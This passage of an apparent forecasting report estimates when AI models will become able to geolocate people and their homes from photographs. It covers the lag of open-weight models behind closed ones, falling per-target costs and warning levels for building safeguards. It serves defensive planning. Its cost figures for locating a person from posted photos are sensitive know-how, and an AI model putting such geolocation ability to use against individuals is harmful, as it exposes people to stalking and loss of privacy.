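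How far open-weight models lag behind frontier models depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

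On Anthropic's photographs, the lag between closed and open-weight models was at least 100 days. Kimi K3 scored 16.7% when it came out on 16 July, and Mythos Preview had passed that level at least 100 days earlier. This is close to the 95-day lag that Raschka calculated for Kimi K3 on general ability, so it is reasonable to assume a lag of three to seven months for geolocation too. If the best closed model crossed 30% in September 2026, an open-weight model would follow between December 2026 and April 2027. If no closed model crosses 30% until August 2027, the range is November 2027 to March 2028.

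The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes better weights, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. Because a model crosses the threshold on the day it is released, the lag at release is the better figure for a forecast. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the general ability of Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September with an index score of 166. The first curve reaches 30% at almost exactly that score, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be at the threshold.

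Assuming that the lag will keep shrinking is riskier. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka's measurement for that day, on a related index, was 93 days. Dborin himself had doubted the line. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. That average was about two months too high for December, a smaller error than the straight line's three months, and it didn't depend on a trend that had to stop at some point.

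### When the price falls far enough

Analyzing photographs alone already costs well under the template's limit of $10 per target. Suppose each photograph uses 2,000 tokens (the units in which companies charge for text and images) of input and 3,000 of output. At the prices in Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026), $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 20 photographs would cost $1.70. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40, they would cost $2.72.

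Finding a named person costs more, because an agent reads and searches at length. If a price halves every *h* months, the time for it to fall from *c* to a target *c*\* is

*h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*c* / *c*\*).

When only one target in 100 was in the candidate pool, a correct name cost between $200 and $800. That cost would have to halve two to four times to reach the ladder's $50. This is a harder case than the ladder's, in which one target in ten is in the pool.

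Recent prices give only a rough idea of *h*. Six weeks after Fable 5's release, Opus 5 nearly matched its ability on many tasks at half the price, but it placed fewer photographs, so the same skill was not available at half the price. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5 did five months earlier, which implies that the price halves about every 15 months. But Fable 5.2 is also more capable, so the price of a fixed ability is probably falling faster than that. If it halves every six months, it will reach $50 in one to two years, and if every 15 months, in two and a half to five years. Open-weight models may determine how fast it falls, since Mozilla found one within two points of Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price.

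### Allowing for tools and growing albums

All of these dates are based on scores from models without maps or search engines. To correct for that, a developer can run one current model with and without tools on the same photographs and convert the gain into time. If tools raise a model's share from 23% to 28%, the date comes about two months earlier on the steeper curve and ten months earlier on the slower one. The tools also improve, so the developer should repeat the comparison with each release.

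A model can cross the threshold without improving if it has more data to work with. Kimi K3 has a 44% chance of locating at least four of 20 independent photographs. If the account's owner posts 20 more, which takes five months at four a month, the chance rises to 92%. A forecast should therefore assume a fixed number of photographs per account or state how fast accounts are likely to grow. It should do the same for the data a searcher can check guesses against, such as property listings and street-level imagery.

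### Setting the warning level

Work on a safeguard that takes six months to build has to begin six months before the harm. The *warning level* is the score at which that work should start. The index rises by about seven points in six months. On the steeper curve with no ceiling, a model seven index points below the 30% level would place 16% of photographs within 1 km, so the warning level is 16%.

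That assumes steady progress, but progress comes in jumps. Fable 5.2 beat the previous index record by five points. A developer that wants six months' notice even after such a jump must subtract another five points, which lowers the warning level to about 10%. On the slower curve, the six-month level would be 27%. The developer has to choose before anyone knows which curve is right, and the lower figure is safer because a warning that comes too early mainly leads to some extra testing.

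For safeguards outside the developer's control, the time to start work depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose social media platforms would take a year to start checking photographs for revealing details. They mainly need to be ready for open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to bypass, as The Decoder notes. If open-weight models follow closed ones by four months, the platforms have to start eight months before the best closed model crosses the threshold, when the best closed model scores about 13%. If the lag shrinks, they have to start earlier. AISI has similarly warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for cyberattacks.

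For the 30% level, these warnings would have come too late to help much. Sonnet 5, the weakest model in Anthropic's test, placed 9.9% of photographs within 1 km, and every other model placed more than 16%. There is still some time before models reach the address level. If scores within 100 m rise as steeply as those within 1 km, the six-month warning for a 25% harm level is about 13%, or just under 8% with the allowance for a jump. Gemini-3.8-Flash already scores 7.5% on mixed photographs. Its score on homes is probably lower, but a developer that wants six months' notice would need to start measuring now.
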